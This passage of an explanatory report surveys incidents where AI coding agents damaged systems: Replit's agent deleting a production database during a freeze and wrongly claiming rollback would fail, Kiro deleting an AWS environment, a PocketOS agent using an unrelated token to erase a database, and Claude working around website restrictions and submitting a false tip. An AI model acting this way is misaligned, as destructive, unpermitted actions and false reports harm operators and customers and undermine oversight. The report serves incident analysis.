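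The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, since the commands still ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working "in development" had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible".

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, wrongly suggesting that the data was lost. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

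When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. These answers, which news reports emphasized, are poor evidence of the cause because the agent wrote them afterwards, in reply to questions, and had just been wrong about the rollback. The record of the commands it ran is more reliable.

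Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it does not depend on the model following an instruction or the user choosing the right mode. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

### Amazon and the question of whose error it was

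In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarizes that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs approval from two people to push a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

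Few details of the task are public. The Decoder reports that, according to a senior AWS employee, the company had already had at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account of the cause. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

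Both sides agree that the role was too broad. That allowed Kiro to delete the environment but does not explain why it did, and Amazon's statement does not mention the deletion. An engineer with the same role might have tried something less drastic first. Still, Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company can narrow a role but cannot be sure what an agent will do. "User error" is slightly generous to Amazon, though, if it routinely let its agents use their operators' permissions.

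Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon first told the newspaper that both cases were "user error, not AI error" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something failed without reaching AWS customers. Outsiders can't easily check even the December case, because AWS never released its internal report on it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes.

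Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. TechTarget took the outage as evidence that even Amazon's own Kiro users did not always have a colleague review the agent's output.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for the meeting that followed listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a longer run of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, adds that someone deleted a reference to such changes before the meeting.

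Amazon replied that only one of the week's incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person carried out the advice, the tool could contribute to the harm without needing any permissions of its own. Amazon also conceded that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

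Accounts of what changed afterwards also conflict. Ars Technica reported in a headline that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. CNBC obtained a note in which the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. The only change Amazon mentions is updated internal guidance.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

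PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), its founder, Crane, had a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 working on a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a separate copy for trying out changes. Crane wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later.

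The agent found that a login credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The deletion required a *token*, a key that lets a program act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, and apparently also the backups stored on the same volume.

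Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the shops had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the shops rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's account, which differs from Crane's on two points.

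Crane had written that every Railway token gave unlimited access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating one and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Crane had also believed the backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disasters.

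Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it covered only the web dashboard. Users who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, while a command sent through Railway's API (its interface for other software) deleted the volume at once. When another customer asked about a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

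After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS and Railway were working on further improvements to Railway's tools.

Crane wanted a stronger safeguard, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. That would have kept the database running, but it would also stop every script that legitimately deletes storage with nobody present. Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated pipelines have long relied on such commands running when sent. A delay doesn't affect those scripts, but the service still goes down until somebody notices and undoes the deletion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with the delay his customers would probably have lost minutes of service and no bookings.

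Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, and the backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. That may be the larger loss, but the account is second-hand, and it isn't clear that a coding agent was responsible.

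### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and looked for a way past it instead of asking. Anthropic has found the same tendency in its own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

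In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

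These incidents add little to what is known about coding agents in delivery pipelines, because they were not attempts to repair software. But they suggest that such behaviour does not come only from careless customers, since the model's developer was running it.

### Patch, permissions or no way back

| Case | The agent's task | What let it do harm | Gate that failed or was missing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
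| Replit | Build a web app | Access to the live database during development | A freeze that nothing enforced | Data recovered |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Resolve an issue | Its operator's overly broad role | Sign-off by two people | Service back after 13 hours |
| Amazon's retail site | Advise an engineer | The engineer's trust in the advice | A check of the advice against a current source | Duration not given for this incident |
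| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | A token with access to the whole account | A delay on deletions through the API | Data recovered, after more than 30 hours |

Reportedly, none of the four incidents started with a faulty patch. In three of them, the agent had far more access than its task required, and narrower access would have prevented the damage or kept it small. The next most important factor was the means of recovery, which could not have prevented the deletions but largely determined whether they were undone in minutes, undone in hours, or led to the loss of three months of bookings.

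Benchmark scores would not have predicted these incidents, because a model could solve every task in SWE-bench and still delete the wrong volume. SWE-bench gives an agent one disposable copy of the code, so the agent cannot confuse a test system with a live one. Agents did confuse the two at PocketOS and in the case Antipov describes.

At Replit and PocketOS, written instructions also prohibited what the agent did. The evidence supports Crane's conclusion that such instructions are advice and that enforcement has to come from the token, the API and the code that handles deletions.

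However, an agent that repairs outages needs permission to restart and replace parts of a running system, and sometimes the right remedy is to delete an environment and rebuild it. Without that permission, the agent can only diagnose the problem. For this kind of work, a reliable way to undo the agent's changes matters more than narrow permissions. It must also restore data, which an automatic rollback of the program does not do.

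Published incidents overrepresent deletions relative to faulty patches, so they don't show that agents' patches are safe. A deletion is sudden, and an investigator can trace it to one command. A faulty patch such as the five-hour one looks like any other bug when it surfaces months later, and probably nobody would report an incident or remember who wrote the code. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the bias is.

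### Why incident reports do not give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a reason to look for such cases. Even with a perfect count, judging how risky agents are would also require the number of jobs that went well, which none of the companies in these four cases has published.

A survey reported by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, comes no closer. It suggests that four in five organizations have had outages as a result of AI code. If each deployment of AI code has a chance q of causing an outage, an organization that makes n deployments has at least one outage with probability

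1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For this to equal 80%, q would have to be 1.6% with 100 deployments but only 0.16% with 1,000. Organizations whose code is ten times safer could therefore produce the same result if they deploy ten times as often. The figure also doesn't show how many organizations had outages from code that people wrote, though presumably nearly all did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives rates for a different kind of incident. It describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were connected by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three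 and a fourth it had already identified, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower only because most of those transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to gain such access. A rate for coding agents would be misleading in the same way if it included tasks that were unlikely to damage a running system, such as edits to a help page.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes test results on behaviour that could lead to an incident, taken from the report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. In coding tests where the evaluators wrote the start of the model's response, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, acted destructively 40–48% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 18–25% of the time. Such tests are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often models act destructively in ordinary use, because the prewritten text may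 make destructive actions more likely.

Anthropic's monitoring, which is closer to ordinary use, found that Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. But one task can take hundreds of responses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include one, though most cases would presumably do no damage.

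People and older automation also cause outages. In October 2025, two months before the Cost Explorer failure, a far larger AWS outage took customers' apps and websites, including ChatGPT, offline for 15 hours. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A fair comparison requires the rates at which agents and people cause outages when doing similar work with similar access.

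Even a company with complete records might have too few outages to make that comparison reliably. Suppose the billing company's engineers make 10,000 production changes in a year and cause two outages, while its agents make 1,000 changes and cause one. The agents' outage rate is five times as high, 0.1% against 0.02%. But because they caused only one outage, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%, so they might be safer than the engineers or far more dangerous. A company the size of Amazon makes enough changes to compare the rates reliably. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the counts.
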